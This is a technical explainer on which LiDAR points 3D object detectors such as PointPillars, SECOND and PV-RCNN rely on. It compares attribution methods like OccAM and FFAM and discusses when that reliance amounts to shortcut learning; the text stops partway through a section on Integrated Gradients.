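# Which LiDAR points 3D object detectors rely on, and when that reliance is a shortcut

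## How a detector turns LiDAR points into boxes, and what counts as a shortcut

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor on a self-driving car fires laser pulses in many directions, times the echoes to measure distance, and records one point in space for each echo strong enough to register. The points from one sweep form a point cloud. A 3D object detector is a neural network that takes this cloud and puts a box around every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist it finds. The car's planning software then uses the boxes.

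Engineers train a detector on point clouds in which people have drawn the correct boxes, but they don't tell it which points to use. It might learn to use a car's whole outline, the edge of the roof, or the bright return from a licence plate, and it could score about equally well on a standard test with any of these. So researchers have tried to measure which points a detector relies on. It is harder to say when that reliance is a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when something changes that should not matter.

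### What one scan contains

A laser pulse stops at the first opaque surface it hits, so a scan has points only on surfaces that face the sensor and have a clear line to it. A car straight ahead, facing away, has points on its rear and perhaps some of its roof, but none on its bonnet. Glass is a partial exception. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) points out that pulses can pass through a side window and hit the driver, which puts points inside the car that a detector may use as a cue. One earlier method for explaining point-cloud networks is based on the assumption that points near an object's centre carry no information. This assumption holds for point clouds made from computer-drawn models, which have points on every side, but fails for real scans.

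Each point has three coordinates and an intensity, which is the strength of the returned pulse. Licence plates and reflectors return strong pulses. But the intensity measured from the same surface changes with distance and with the sensor, and *Deep Learning for LiDAR Point Clouds in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lists this variation among the main difficulties of LiDAR data.

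Distance has an even larger effect on the number of points. Neighbouring pulses leave the sensor at a fixed angle α, so they land r·tan(α) apart on a surface that squarely faces the sensor at distance r. This gap grows in proportion to distance both horizontally and vertically, so the number of points on a given surface falls with the square of distance. Take the rear of a car, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, and a sensor with a spacing of 0.2° horizontally and 0.4° vertically. At 10 m, the points are 3.5 cm apart horizontally and 7 cm apart vertically, and the rear returns about 1,100 of them. At 50 m, the gaps are 17 cm and 35 cm, and about 44 points remain, in roughly ten columns of four or five. The widely used Velodyne HDL-64E sensor collects more than 100,000 points per scan, according to *LiDAR R-CNN* (2021), so the distant car would account for less than one point in two thousand.

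The loss with distance is smaller once a detector groups nearby points, as most do. Schinagl and colleagues divided scans from KITTI, a driving dataset described below, into 20 cm cubes and found that a car at 10 m occupies about four times as many cubes as a car at 50 m. The number of points falls 25-fold over the same distance, but many points on the nearer car share a cube.

### Why the box covers surfaces the laser never reached

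A detector describes each object with a class label, a confidence score and a box defined by seven numbers: the three coordinates of its centre, its length, width and height, and its heading. The people who label training data draw the box around the whole object, including its hidden sides. A planner needs the whole box because a car takes up its full length on the road even if no laser pulse hit its front bumper.

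For a car seen from directly behind, the points determine the width, the height and the position of the near face, but give almost no information about the length. The detector has to infer the length from a size prior, which is what it has learned about typical cars, and an error in the length also moves the centre of the box. The detector therefore measures some parts of the box and infers others, and the two may depend on different points.

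### Pillars, voxels and points

An ordinary image network needs a regular grid, but a point cloud is an unordered list. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) creates a grid by dividing the ground into 16 cm squares and treating everything above each square as a vertical column, or pillar. About 97% of the pillars in a typical scan are empty, and the detector skips them. It gives each point in an occupied pillar nine numbers: its coordinates and intensity, its offset from the average position of the pillar's points, and its horizontal offset from the pillar's centre. A small network turns these numbers into 64 features, and for each feature the detector keeps only the largest value among the pillar's points. The result is a flat picture of the scene from above, which a 2D image network can process at 62 scans a second.

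The detector keeps only the largest value of each of the 64 features across a pillar's points, so a point that holds none of those maxima influences the output only by slightly shifting the pillar's average position. Shang, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *PointLAM*, add that such a point also receives no training signal through this step, and argue that weak but structurally important points are neglected as a result. They are partly arguing for their own replacement for the step, but they are right about the training signal.

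Voxel-based detectors divide the height as well. The blocks, or voxels, in *SECOND*, by Yan, Mao and Li (2018), measure 20 cm by 20 cm on the ground and 40 cm in height, so points on a car's roof and bumper always fall into different cells. Only about 0.5% of the voxels contain any points, so SECOND uses sparse convolution, which does the 3D calculation only where there are points. The network then flattens the result into a view from above. SECOND and PointPillars both start from anchors, which are template boxes at regular positions and in two orientations, and predict corrections to them. SECOND's car anchor is 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.56 m high, based on averages in its training data. The length correction is the logarithm of the true length divided by the anchor's length, so an output of zero leaves the box at the average car length.

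Point-based detectors do not use a grid. *PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) sorts the points of the whole scene into foreground and background, proposes boxes from the foreground points, and refines each box with the points it contains. Processing a full scan this way takes a lot of computation, so PointRCNN keeps 16,384 points and discards the rest. PV-RCNN (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) is a hybrid in which a voxel network proposes the boxes and a point-based stage corrects them. The second stage works from a small set of keypoints (2,048 on KITTI), which an algorithm spreads as widely as possible over the scan. Each keypoint collects features from the voxels around it. Another small network, trained to tell whether a keypoint lies inside a labelled box, reduces the influence of background keypoints, so PV-RCNN's preference for points on objects is partly built in.

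Grid-based designs lead today. Shang and colleagues describe voxel methods as mainstream, and Voxel Mamba and LION, which process the occupied voxels as long sequences, have the best results in the nuScenes comparison in a 2025 survey, *All You Need for Object Detection*. Many recent detectors have also dropped anchors and predict object centres directly, so their architecture has no preset average car size and they learn typical sizes entirely from training. Schinagl and colleagues examined PointPillars, SECOND and PV-RCNN, so their findings may not hold for newer detectors.

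### How benchmarks decide that a detector has found something

A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with the labelled one, so a benchmark needs a rule for when the two match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose a detector gets the size of a 3.9 m car exactly right but places the box d metres too far forward. The boxes share 3.9 − d metres of length and together cover 3.9 + d, which gives

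IoU = (3.9 − d) / (3.9 + d).

The IoU falls to 0.7 when d reaches 69 cm. A sideways error of 28 cm has the same effect for a car 1.6 m wide. Errors in several directions compound, so a box shifted by a tenth of the car's length, width and height at once has an IoU of only 0.57.

Recall is the share of real objects that some predicted box matches, and precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object. Changing the confidence threshold for reporting a box can raise one at the expense of the other. Average precision summarizes this tradeoff in one number. In the version Li and colleagues give, it is the mean of the best precision the detector achieves at or above each of eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). Averaging over object classes gives mean average precision (mAP), the main figure in most papers.

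Most of the research uses three public datasets. KITTI, recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, with a 64-beam LiDAR, has 7,518 test scans and 7,481 training scans, which researchers commonly split into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Its labels cover only objects visible in the forward camera, and by convention detectors receive only the points in that camera's view. A detection counts as correct at an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in American cities, also with a 64-beam LiDAR, uses the same thresholds, with 0.7 applying to all vehicles, and has a second score that accounts for heading.

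nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore with a sparser 32-beam LiDAR, does not use IoU for matching at all. It compares the centres of the two boxes on the ground plane, at cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and averages the results. The difference matters a good deal here. Suppose a detector centres its box perfectly but makes it half as long as the car. The IoU is 0.5, so KITTI records a miss. nuScenes records a hit at all four cut-offs, and the error appears only in a separate size score.

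A drop in recall after points are removed can therefore mean that the detector misses the object entirely or that it reports a slightly worse box. Schinagl and colleagues considered IoU alone too coarse for their purposes and compared position, rotation and size separately. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) altered nuScenes scans with adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to make detectors fail. For objects that the detectors still identified correctly, the attacks degraded heading estimates more than position or size. Such heading errors would mislead a planner that uses heading to predict where a car will go next, but they would barely affect mAP.

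### When reliance is a shortcut

This report takes its definition of a shortcut from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that fits the training examples and works on new examples from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The rule the network's designers intended works on those data too.

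Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout. When the layout changes, its accuracy falls to chance, because it learned the positions of the objects and ignored their shapes.

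An ordinary benchmark score therefore cannot expose a shortcut. KITTI's validation scans come from the same sensor and the same part of Germany as its training scans, so any regularity of that sensor or those cars appears in both. Someone also has to say what the intended rule is, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". For vehicle detection, few would dispute that the detector should box anything that is plainly a vehicle, whatever its make or shape.

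Suppose a detector misses a car when the car's roof points are removed. This shows reliance on the roof, meaning a measured drop in detection, placement or sizing when those points are removed. The reliance is concentrated if the roof has a small share of the car's points but accounts for most of the effect. An attribution map, which scores every point by its estimated contribution to one detection, can suggest the same thing. This reliance doesn't make the roof a shortcut, because the roof is part of the car and nearly all cars have one. Geirhos and colleagues say that ignoring some evidence can be beneficial. And at 50 m, with 44 points available, any detector will have to rely heavily on a few of them.

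The detector has a shortcut if it fails on objects that are clearly vehicles but lack the usual roof cue, such as a convertible with its top down or a low flatbed trailer. If it draws correct boxes around these, then in ordinary cars it relies on the roof over other good cues, which may be sensible.

As a rule of thumb, Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance equally well. This is good advice for interpreting a high benchmark score, which does not show that a detector has grasped the shape of cars in general. But claiming that the detector relies on a particular shortcut, in a particular region, requires separate evidence.

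### Necessity tests and sufficiency tests

Most experiments on region reliance test either necessity or sufficiency. A necessity test removes points and checks whether the detection disappears. A sufficiency test adds a few points, or keeps only a few, and checks whether they alone produce a detection. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar cases in photographs. Image classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach, which suggests that they need the grass. They also label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, which suggests that the landscape is enough.

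These photographs are strong evidence of a shortcut because grass is not part of a cow. With LiDAR, the region under test usually belongs to the object, so the evidence is weaker. Removing a car's roof takes away a familiar cue but also real evidence that a vehicle is there, and a careful human annotator might hesitate over what is left. Geirhos and colleagues require a good test on unfamiliar data to have "a well-defined intended solution". If an experimenter deletes so much of a car that nobody could say what the remaining points belong to, the test has no right answer, and failing it shows very little. A minimum control would be to remove the same number of points from elsewhere on the car and compare how much the detector's performance drops.

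Deleting points can also create shapes that a LiDAR rarely records, such as a car with a rectangular hole in its roof, and the detector may be failing because of the hole's strange shape. Deleting points in patterns that resemble real occlusion can reduce this problem. Schinagl and colleagues justify removing whole blocks of neighbouring points by arguing that one object partly hiding another has a similar effect.

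A necessity test can also miss reliance. For example, if a detector accepts either a roof edge or a windscreen pillar as proof of a car, it still finds the car when only one of them is deleted. Testing them one at a time therefore makes both seem unimportant, even though the detector may use nothing else.

Sufficiency tests have a different weakness. If a detector predicts a car box from twenty points in the shape of a bumper, it may be using a shortcut, or it may be responding correctly to limited evidence. A real car behind a parked van can return only twenty points, all from its bumper, and a detector that needed points from the rest of the car would be dangerous. A positive result shows that the points are enough in that setting, but not that the detector ignores other points when they are present. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger when the added points could not plausibly come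 from a vehicle, because a car box is then clearly wrong.

A region can be both necessary for a detection and enough to produce it without being a shortcut, because it might really distinguish vehicles from everything else on the road. Identifying a shortcut also requires testing the detector with a change that leaves the correct answer the same. Adversarial attacks are roughly this kind of change, and Geirhos and colleagues regard successful attacks as a sign that "something akin to shortcut learning" may be going on. In nuScenes experiments by Chandorkar and colleagues, attacks that shifted existing points cut average precision on cars by 65.5% for CenterPoint, a voxel-based detector, and by 10.0% for PointPillars. Attacks that added points cut it by 3.9% for CenterPoint and 85.4% for PointPillars. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that detectors memorise specific geometric templates and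 typical point densities.

That may well be right, but an attack searches for whatever change does the most damage, and the drop alone does not show which part of the car the detector had been using. To show that the roof is a shortcut, an experiment would have to vary only the roof, preferably using scans of real vehicles. Scans of a few hundred convertibles would be more informative than scans of many thousands of ordinary cars with the roof points deleted.

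## Removing points at random to find which ones matter

Deleting some points from a scan and running the detector again can show which points it needs. OccAM (occlusion-based attribution maps) does this thousands of times with random deletions, then uses the results to score every point in the scan for each detected object. Schinagl and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as, to their knowledge, the first method to produce such point-level maps for LiDAR detectors. Earlier maps for point clouds covered only classifiers, which name one object and don't have to locate it. Schinagl and colleagues tested OccAM on detectors from 2018 to 2020.

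OccAM needs only a detector's input and output, so it works on any architecture. Later methods, such as the one in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), use gradients to trace a detection back through the network.

### Forerunners in photographs

OccAM adapts *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a technique for images. *RISE* covers random patches in many copies of a photograph, records a classifier's confidence in its answer for each copy, and scores each pixel by the average confidence over the copies that left it visible. It covers patches because single pixels allow far too many combinations, and because scattered changes to single pixels can alter a network's output regardless of what the picture shows.

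A detector returns many boxes, so the method also needs a rule for choosing which box in the masked image to compare with the original. D-RISE, from *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020), picks the most similar one. Its similarity score multiplies the overlap of the boxes, the agreement of their class probabilities and, where the detector provides one, a score for whether the box contains any object. With 5,000 masks per image, the maps showed that detectors often use things outside the box, such as the tap above a sink.

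The same team checked whether the maps could expose a shortcut they had planted. They put a coloured dot at a top corner of every fire hydrant and stop sign box in a set of training images, then trained a detector on them. On images without dots, the detector's average precision fell by about 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, with no loss for other classes. A dot on an empty background could produce a false hydrant, and the D-RISE map for that detection highlighted the dot. These results are strong evidence of a shortcut, but the drop in precision is surprisingly small given that the dot was a perfect cue in training. The detector had clearly learned what hydrants look like as well.

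### How OccAM thins out a scan

OccAM divides space into 20 cm cubes and, in each masked copy, keeps or deletes all the points in a cube together. Deleting points independently would almost never remove a whole part of a car. If a door has 100 points spread over 10 cubes, and the chance of deletion is 85%, deleting points independently would remove the whole door in about one copy in eleven million (0.85^100), while deleting whole cubes would remove it in about one in five (0.85^10).

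The grid shifts and rotates at random for every copy, so two neighbouring points share a cube in only some copies. Over many copies, their scores can therefore differ even if the points are much less than 20 cm apart.

The chance of keeping a cube depends on its distance from the sensor. If OccAM deletes too little of a nearby car, the detector finds it in every copy, and if it deletes too much of a distant one, the detector never finds it. Neither result helps to tell the points apart. Schinagl and colleagues measured how the density of occupied cubes, ρ, falls with distance r, and set the probability of keeping a cube to

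P(r) = λ / ρ(r),

choosing the constant λ so that P is 0.15 at 25 m. A cube on a car at 50 m is roughly four times as likely to survive as one on a car at 10 m, which offsets the fourfold difference in the number of cubes they occupy. With this adjustment, the detector's average performance on the masked copies was nearly the same at all distances. With a fixed probability it depended strongly on distance, and the maps would have been useful only within a narrow range.

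OccAM makes 3,000 copies of each scan and keeps a cube 25 m away in about 450 of them. For PointPillars, this takes 50 seconds per scan on one graphics card, and the same runs produce maps for every object in the scan. Maps from 100 copies are very noisy. The main regions are visible with 300 copies, and the maps hardly improve beyond about 3,000.

### Comparing the boxes

For each copy, OccAM compares the original detection with every box the detector reports and keeps the highest similarity. The similarity of two boxes is the product of six terms.

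| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Class | 1 if the labels match, otherwise 0 |
| Overlap | 1 if the boxes overlap at all, otherwise 0 |
| Confidence | The new box's confidence score |
| Position | 1 minus the distance between the centres in metres, with a minimum of 0 |
| Size | IoU of the boxes after aligning their centres and headings |
| Heading | 1 minus the difference in heading in radians, with a minimum of 0 |

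Suppose the detector still finds a car in a masked copy, with a confidence of 0.8, a centre 20 cm off, a size IoU of 0.9 and a heading 0.1 radians (about 6°) off. The similarity is the product of the scores for confidence (0.8), position (0.8), size (0.9) and heading (0.9), which is 0.52. It falls to zero if the centre is at least 1 m off or the heading at least 57° off. A detector that boxes a car perfectly but mistakes its front for its rear therefore gets the same score as one that misses the car.

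### What a score means

The score of point j for one detection is

ψ_j = Σ_i S_i ω_ij / Σ_i ω_ij,

where S_i is the similarity in copy i, and ω_ij is 1 if that copy kept the point and 0 if it did not. In other words, the score is the average similarity over the copies that kept the point.

For example, a scan of one car might be copied four times, with different points removed from each copy. The first copy keeps a roof point and a door point and has a similarity of 0.8. The second keeps only the roof point (0.7), the third only the door point (0.1), and the fourth neither (0). A point's score is the average similarity of the copies that keep it, so the roof point scores (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75 and the door point scores (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. Keeping a point in a distant hedge makes no difference to the detection, so on average it would score 0.40, the average over all four copies, rather than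 zero. The door point scores only 0.05 more than that, so it barely matters.

The RISE score has the same form, and Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) call it "mean when included" in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Other methods also subtract the average over the copies without the point. That would give 0.70 for the roof point (0.75 − 0.05) and 0.10 for the door point (0.45 − 0.35), and these scores are much easier to interpret. In *Explaining 3D Object Detection Through Shapley Value-Based Attribution Map*, Kuroki and Yamasaki also compare outputs with and without a point, using a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players.

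Subtracting the overall average from each point's score would hardly change the ranking within one object's map. The result equals (1 − P) times the difference between having and lacking the point, and P is nearly constant across one car. Comparisons between maps are less reliable, because a score of 0.45 could be high for one detector and below average for another that copes better with sparse scans.

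### Roofs, licence plates and heads

Schinagl and colleagues first examined PointPillars on KITTI. For cars, licence plates stood out, which they attribute to the plates' high reflectance. Roof rails also scored highly, as did the A-pillars beside the windscreen and the B-pillars between the front and rear doors. Laser pulses pass through the glass around these pillars, so the pillars have a distinctive shape in a scan. They may matter most when another object hides the plate or the sensor sees only the car's side.

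For pedestrians, the outline of the head and shoulders consistently scored highest, though experiments that covered or deleted chosen body parts gave a conflicting result about heads. For cyclists, the same outline mattered, as did the bicycle's front and rear reflectors.

The maps of false detections are more revealing. PointPillars detected a dumpster as a car, and the high-scoring points lay at its top rear, where a car might have a roof rail. It also drew a car box around a trailer, apparently because of the trailer's licence plate. In both cases the detector responded to a part of another object that resembles part of a car.

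A striking map may not be typical, so Schinagl and colleagues also averaged the maps by class. They scaled all the boxes to one size, turned them to face the same way, and averaged the scores in each small region. Plates and head-and-shoulder outlines stood out again.

### How the detectors differ

In the average maps for cars, the roof was important to PointPillars, SECOND and PV-RCNN, and the doors mattered little. The detectors differed most on plates and A-pillars. Plates mattered most to PointPillars, less to PV-RCNN, and least to SECOND. A-pillars mattered little to PointPillars, more to SECOND, and most to PV-RCNN. Schinagl and colleagues attribute these differences to how finely each detector divides the scan, with PointPillars' columns the coarsest. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with their individual PointPillars maps, in which they describe the A-pillar as very distinctive.

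They also retrained PointPillars without intensity values. Its map shifted from the plates towards the edges of the car and came to resemble SECOND's. This shift is the study's best evidence for why plates matter. The retrained detector still received the plates' coordinates, so the original must have relied on the plates mainly because of their brightness.

Schinagl and colleagues do not report whether the retrained detector found fewer cars. An earlier experiment suggests that any drop could be small. In *3D Object Detection From LiDAR Data Using Distance Dependent Feature Extraction*, Engels, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2020) turned KITTI scans into images seen from above and trained the same car detector on several versions. Average precision on cars of moderate difficulty was 73.1% with height, intensity and density, 73.1% with heights alone, and 72.9% with only a record of which cells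 contained a point. However, their network started from weights trained on photographs, and they think its normalization steps discard exact values early. A detector that uses intensity better might lose more without it.

Plates can't matter equally at all distances either. Engels and colleagues measured 226 points on a car at 24 m, spaced 8 cm apart horizontally and 13 cm vertically. A standard German plate is 52 cm wide and 11 cm high, so at most one row of six or seven points would land on it. A car at 43 m had 25 points, in rows 22 cm apart, so about half the time none would land on the plate. Any reliance on plates must therefore come mostly from nearer cars, but the average maps combine cars at all distances, so they can't show this.

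For SECOND trained on Waymo, the roof and A-pillars were again important, while the weight on plates, lights and the areas around the wheels varied. The country and sensor were also different, and Waymo puts cars and trucks in a single class, so we cannot tell from this comparison what caused the difference. *FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split with a gradient-based method. Detectors trained on KITTI concentrated on a car's four corners, while those trained on Waymo concentrated on the front, the back and the A-pillars. The Waymo detectors included DCDet, from 2024, so A-pillars, at least, seem to matter to some newer designs too.

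### Whether high-scoring points really matter

To test the maps, Schinagl and colleagues deleted points from inside each detected box in order of score and compared the new boxes with the original ones. Deleting the highest-scoring points first degraded the detections much faster than deleting points at random, and deleting the lowest-scoring points first degraded them more slowly. The random deletions were a fair baseline because they also stayed inside the boxes, rather than including points far from any object. The result shows that the scores predict the effect of deleting more points, but it's weaker evidence about how the detector uses an intact scan, because the scores also came from deleting points.

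They also checked whether each map's highest-scoring point lay inside the labelled box. It did for 90% of correct detections, and for 97% once they enlarged the boxes by a tenth. KITTI's boxes leave out wing mirrors, so for some cars the top point may well be on a mirror. But this test measures agreement with human labels, which is a serious flaw when looking for shortcuts. Petsiuk and colleagues had already objected in the RISE paper that if a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, a correct map would fail such a test.

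Liu and colleagues compared OccAM with their own method and found its maps noisy. They deleted points in order of score and averaged the remaining IoU during deletion, so a lower average means a better ranking. For SECOND on KITTI, OccAM scored 0.286 and their method 0.071. For CenterPoint on Waymo, OccAM scored 0.562, worse than the 0.332 of Grad-CAM, a method designed for image classifiers. They attribute this to Waymo scans having more points, which makes it harder for random masks to cover enough combinations.

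That explanation makes sense. Suppose the similarity varies by about 0.3 from copy to copy. After 450 copies, a useless point's score would still be off by about 0.014 (0.3/√450). Among tens of thousands of background points, some will have scores that are too high by several times that amount, and they will outrank car points that matter only a little.

Another of their comparisons is weaker evidence against OccAM than it seems. Only 2.3% of the total score in OccAM's KITTI maps fell inside the object's box, compared with 66% for their own method. But OccAM gives even a useless point a score close to the average similarity, so the scores of all the background points add up to a large total even if every point on the car scores higher than any of them.

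### Boxes with nothing inside

When Schinagl and colleagues deleted every point inside the detected boxes, neither the IoU nor the confidence fell to zero on average, so the detector was evidently also using the surroundings. They then found that PointPillars sometimes detects an object in a box that contains no points even in the original scan. Using the maps, they traced these detections to distinctive gaps in the points on the ground.

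A car blocks the pulses that would have hit the road behind it, so it leaves a shadow with no ground points. A dark, glossy car might return very few pulses and still leave this shadow. A detector that infers a car from the shadow could then be correct, and useful to a planner that would otherwise plan for an empty road.

To make these maps, Schinagl and colleagues had to double the probability of keeping a point at 25 m to 0.3, because the detector easily loses detections without points. With the usual setting, OccAM deletes about 85% of the ground points at that distance, which makes a gap in the ground hard to see. The standard maps may therefore understate how much a detector uses the ground around an ordinary car.

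### Which findings suggest a shortcut

The ground gaps are the best candidate for a shortcut, because a gap is not part of a vehicle and can have other causes, such as a puddle that reflects pulses away from the sensor. If PointPillars reports a car wherever a gap has roughly the right shape, it is using a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term. Schinagl and colleagues give examples but no count, so it isn't clear how often this happens. One could test for it by cutting car-shaped gaps into scans of empty road and counting the car boxes that PointPillars reports.

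Licence plates are a more doubtful case. They are part of the car, and almost every car on a German road has them. But trailers have them too, and the false detection of a trailer shows that relying on plates can cause errors. The brightness of a plate also depends on the sensor and on dirt, neither of which should affect whether a detector finds a car. An experiment that changes only the plate, like the dot experiment with hydrants, is still missing. A simple version would lower the intensity of the plate points in otherwise untouched scans. If recall hardly changed, the plate would be one cue among several. PointPillars learned to use edges when it had no intensity values, but this does not show that the original detector can fall back on edges when a plate is dirty.

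The findings on roofs, pillars, heads and shoulders do not suggest a shortcut. These parts belong to the object and often remain visible when a parked car or low wall hides the rest, so relying on them heavily would be reasonable. The dumpster example shows that a roof-like edge can contribute to a mistake, but one example isn't enough to tell how the detector treats vehicles without a normal roof.

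### Separating finding a car from measuring it

The overall similarity combines whether the detector found the car with how well it placed and sized the box. A point could score highly because, without it, the detector misses the car or makes the box 30 cm too long. Schinagl and colleagues therefore made separate average maps for confidence, position, size and heading, using PointPillars on KITTI. The predicted heading of cars depended mainly on points on the roof, while points on the A-pillars were more important for size.

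Liu and colleagues made similar maps for SECOND and got different results. Points at the car's four corners mattered most for its position, length, width, heading and confidence, and only height depended mainly on points at the top. For cyclists, height depended heavily on the head. The height results make geometric sense, because an object's highest points directly show how tall it is. For heading, PointPillars apparently relies on the roof and SECOND on the corners. Both the detector and the method differed between the studies, so either could explain the difference.

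Even OccAM's separate maps probably don't fully distinguish the points the detector uses to measure a car from those it uses to find it. If the detector misses the car in a masked copy, there is no box whose heading or size can be compared, so the copy presumably scores zero on every term. A point that helps the detector find the car would then also raise the scores for heading and size. Averaging only over the copies in which the detector still found the car would separate the two kinds of points better.

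### Masked scans and interacting points

Schinagl and colleagues compare deleted cubes to real occlusion, and the comparison holds for a single cube. But a parked van hides one continuous part of a car, whereas OccAM keeps a random 15% of the cubes on a car 25 m away, scattered over its body. Hardly any real scans look like that, and the detectors were not trained on such scans.

This matters most when comparing detectors. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on how much two models' outputs can differ after features are removed, but the bound guarantees almost nothing when the altered inputs are unrealistic. Two models that agree on every real input can then get different maps of which points matter. Some of the contrast between PointPillars and SECOND could therefore come from how each handles scans with points removed at random, rather than from which points each uses in real scans.

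Images have a related problem. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that current networks offer no way to remove a feature without retraining. Researchers usually substitute a neutral value such as black, but a black pixel can also be a real part of a picture. Points deleted from a LiDAR scan don't need a replacement, because a scan can contain any number of points, but their absence isn't neutral either, as the detections from ground gaps show.

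A single score per point also hides how points work together. Suppose a detector reaches a similarity of 0.8 if it sees either the roof edge or the A-pillar, and zero if it sees neither. For simplicity, assume each part fills one cube, which is kept with probability 0.15. Keeping the roof edge then raises the average similarity from 0.12 to 0.8, a difference of 0.68. If the detector instead needs both parts to reach 0.8, keeping the roof edge raises the average only from 0 to 0.12, because the A-pillar is usually missing. At a keep-probability of 0.5, the difference would be 0.4 in both cases, so it could not distinguish the two rules.

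OccAM therefore favours points that can support a detection with little help from other points, which makes it closer to a sufficiency test than the word "removing" suggests. It also picks up cues that can stand in for each other, which deleting one part at a time does not. But it may undervalue large, plain surfaces. A 20 cm piece of a car door looks like a piece of any flat wall, and the door might be informative only when most of it is present. The low scores for doors show that scattered fragments are of little use to these detectors, but a complete door could still matter a good deal.

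## Tracing a detection back through the network

OccAM runs the detector thousands of times on each scan because it uses only the input and the output. A researcher with access to the network can inspect its intermediate values, or calculate how the output would change if a point moved slightly. This takes one run or a few dozen. But these methods make their own assumptions, some of which fit LiDAR scans badly.

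### Single-object classifiers

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that classifies the single object in a small point cloud. It computes features for every point and summarizes the object by keeping only the largest value of each feature, a step that PointPillars later applied within each pillar. The points that supply at least one of these maxima are called critical points, and in plots they trace the object's skeleton. Removing other points does not change the summary.

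The network can do nearly as well without its critical points. When *Learning to Sample* (2018) deleted all of them, PointNet's accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%, presumably because a neighbour with nearly the same features took the place of each deleted point. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *InfoCons* that critical points show what enters the network's summary but not how the later layers use it.

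A gradient takes the later layers into account, because it measures how fast the final output changes as an input changes. But a point is either present or absent, so deletion has no gradient. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018), Zheng, Chen and colleagues replaced deleting a point with moving it towards the object's centre. A point scores highly if the classifier's error would rise steeply as the point started moving inwards.

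This method assumes that central points carry no information, which is false for real scans, and the method has problems even with computer-drawn models. Li and colleagues found that it picked out points clustered at the corners for networks with very different designs, which suggests that the maps depend more on the method than on the network. They also report that PointNet classifies 1,024 points at a single position as a guitar with 99.2% certainty, so a collapsed cloud is evidently not a blank input.

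### FFAM's three phases

Gradients are also harder to use on LiDAR detectors such as PointPillars and SECOND, which begin by assigning each point to a pillar or voxel. A small movement usually leaves the point in the same cell, while a slightly larger one moves it to the next. The gradient doesn't capture that jump. Schinagl and colleagues gave this kind of step as one reason for treating detectors as black boxes.

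FFAM (feature factorization activation map), the method of Liu and colleagues, gets around this by starting inside the network, where SECOND has already turned the points into voxel features. These features form a table F with a row for each occupied voxel and a column for each feature. In the first phase, FFAM approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

F ≈ HW.

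Each of the 64 rows of W is a "concept", a combination of features that recurs across voxels and may correspond to a wheel, a roof or a licence plate. H gives the strength of each concept in each voxel. FFAM sums the 64 weights in H for voxel i to get a score V_i, which is the same whichever object in the scan is being explained.

The second phase makes the map specific to one detection. FFAM writes the detection as a list of numbers for position, size, heading and confidence, adds up their absolute values, and computes the gradient of this sum with respect to every voxel feature. The absolute gradients in voxel i add up to ω_i. After rescaling both scores, FFAM multiplies them:

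M_i = Φ(ω_i) · Φ(V_i),

where Φ is the rescaling. A voxel therefore scores highly only if it expresses many concepts and also affects this particular box. Using just one number from the list, such as the length, gives a map for that property.

The third phase passes the scores back to the points. Each point's score is a weighted average of the scores of up to 16 voxels within two grid steps, with nearer voxels weighted more.

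The second phase has two weaknesses. It gives every number in the list the same weight, so a feature that would shift the box by 10 cm counts as much as one that would change the confidence by 0.1. It also uses absolute gradients, so evidence against a detection can score as highly as evidence for it.

### How faithful FFAM's maps are

FFAM ranked points much better than OccAM in the deletion test. Liu and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, adding points to an empty scene in order of score and averaging the IoU as they were added. The gap was much smaller than in the deletion test, with FFAM scoring 0.907 and OccAM 0.863. FFAM's highest-scoring point lay inside the labelled box for 99.1% of detections, compared with 94.6% for OccAM and 9.3% for Grad-CAM, which explains a whole class at once and can't single out an object.

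Most of the success in the deletion test comes from the gradient, which scored 0.082 on its own (lower is better). Upsampling improved this to 0.076 and factorization to 0.071. Factorization had a larger effect on measures of agreement with the labels, raising the share of the total score inside the box from 56% to 66%. But the two extra phases did not improve the insertion score. Liu and colleagues think this is because detectors partly rely on neighbouring context, which the more compact maps leave out.

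Liu and colleagues also averaged the maps of correct and false detections separately. The two averages looked alike, although the false detections had only about a third of the point density. They conclude that SECOND makes false detections where it finds a pattern similar to that of a real object. But at KITTI's threshold, a box on a real car with an IoU of 0.65 also counts as false, and its map would resemble that of a correct detection. The similarity would be good evidence for a shortcut if all the false detections were things like dumpsters.

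### Integrated Gradients

FFAM computes gradients only at the original scan. Suppose a detector's confidence rises with the brightness x of a licence plate until x reaches 1 and then stays level, so f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plate looks irrelevant, even though the detector would lose all its confidence if the plate's brightness fell to 0.

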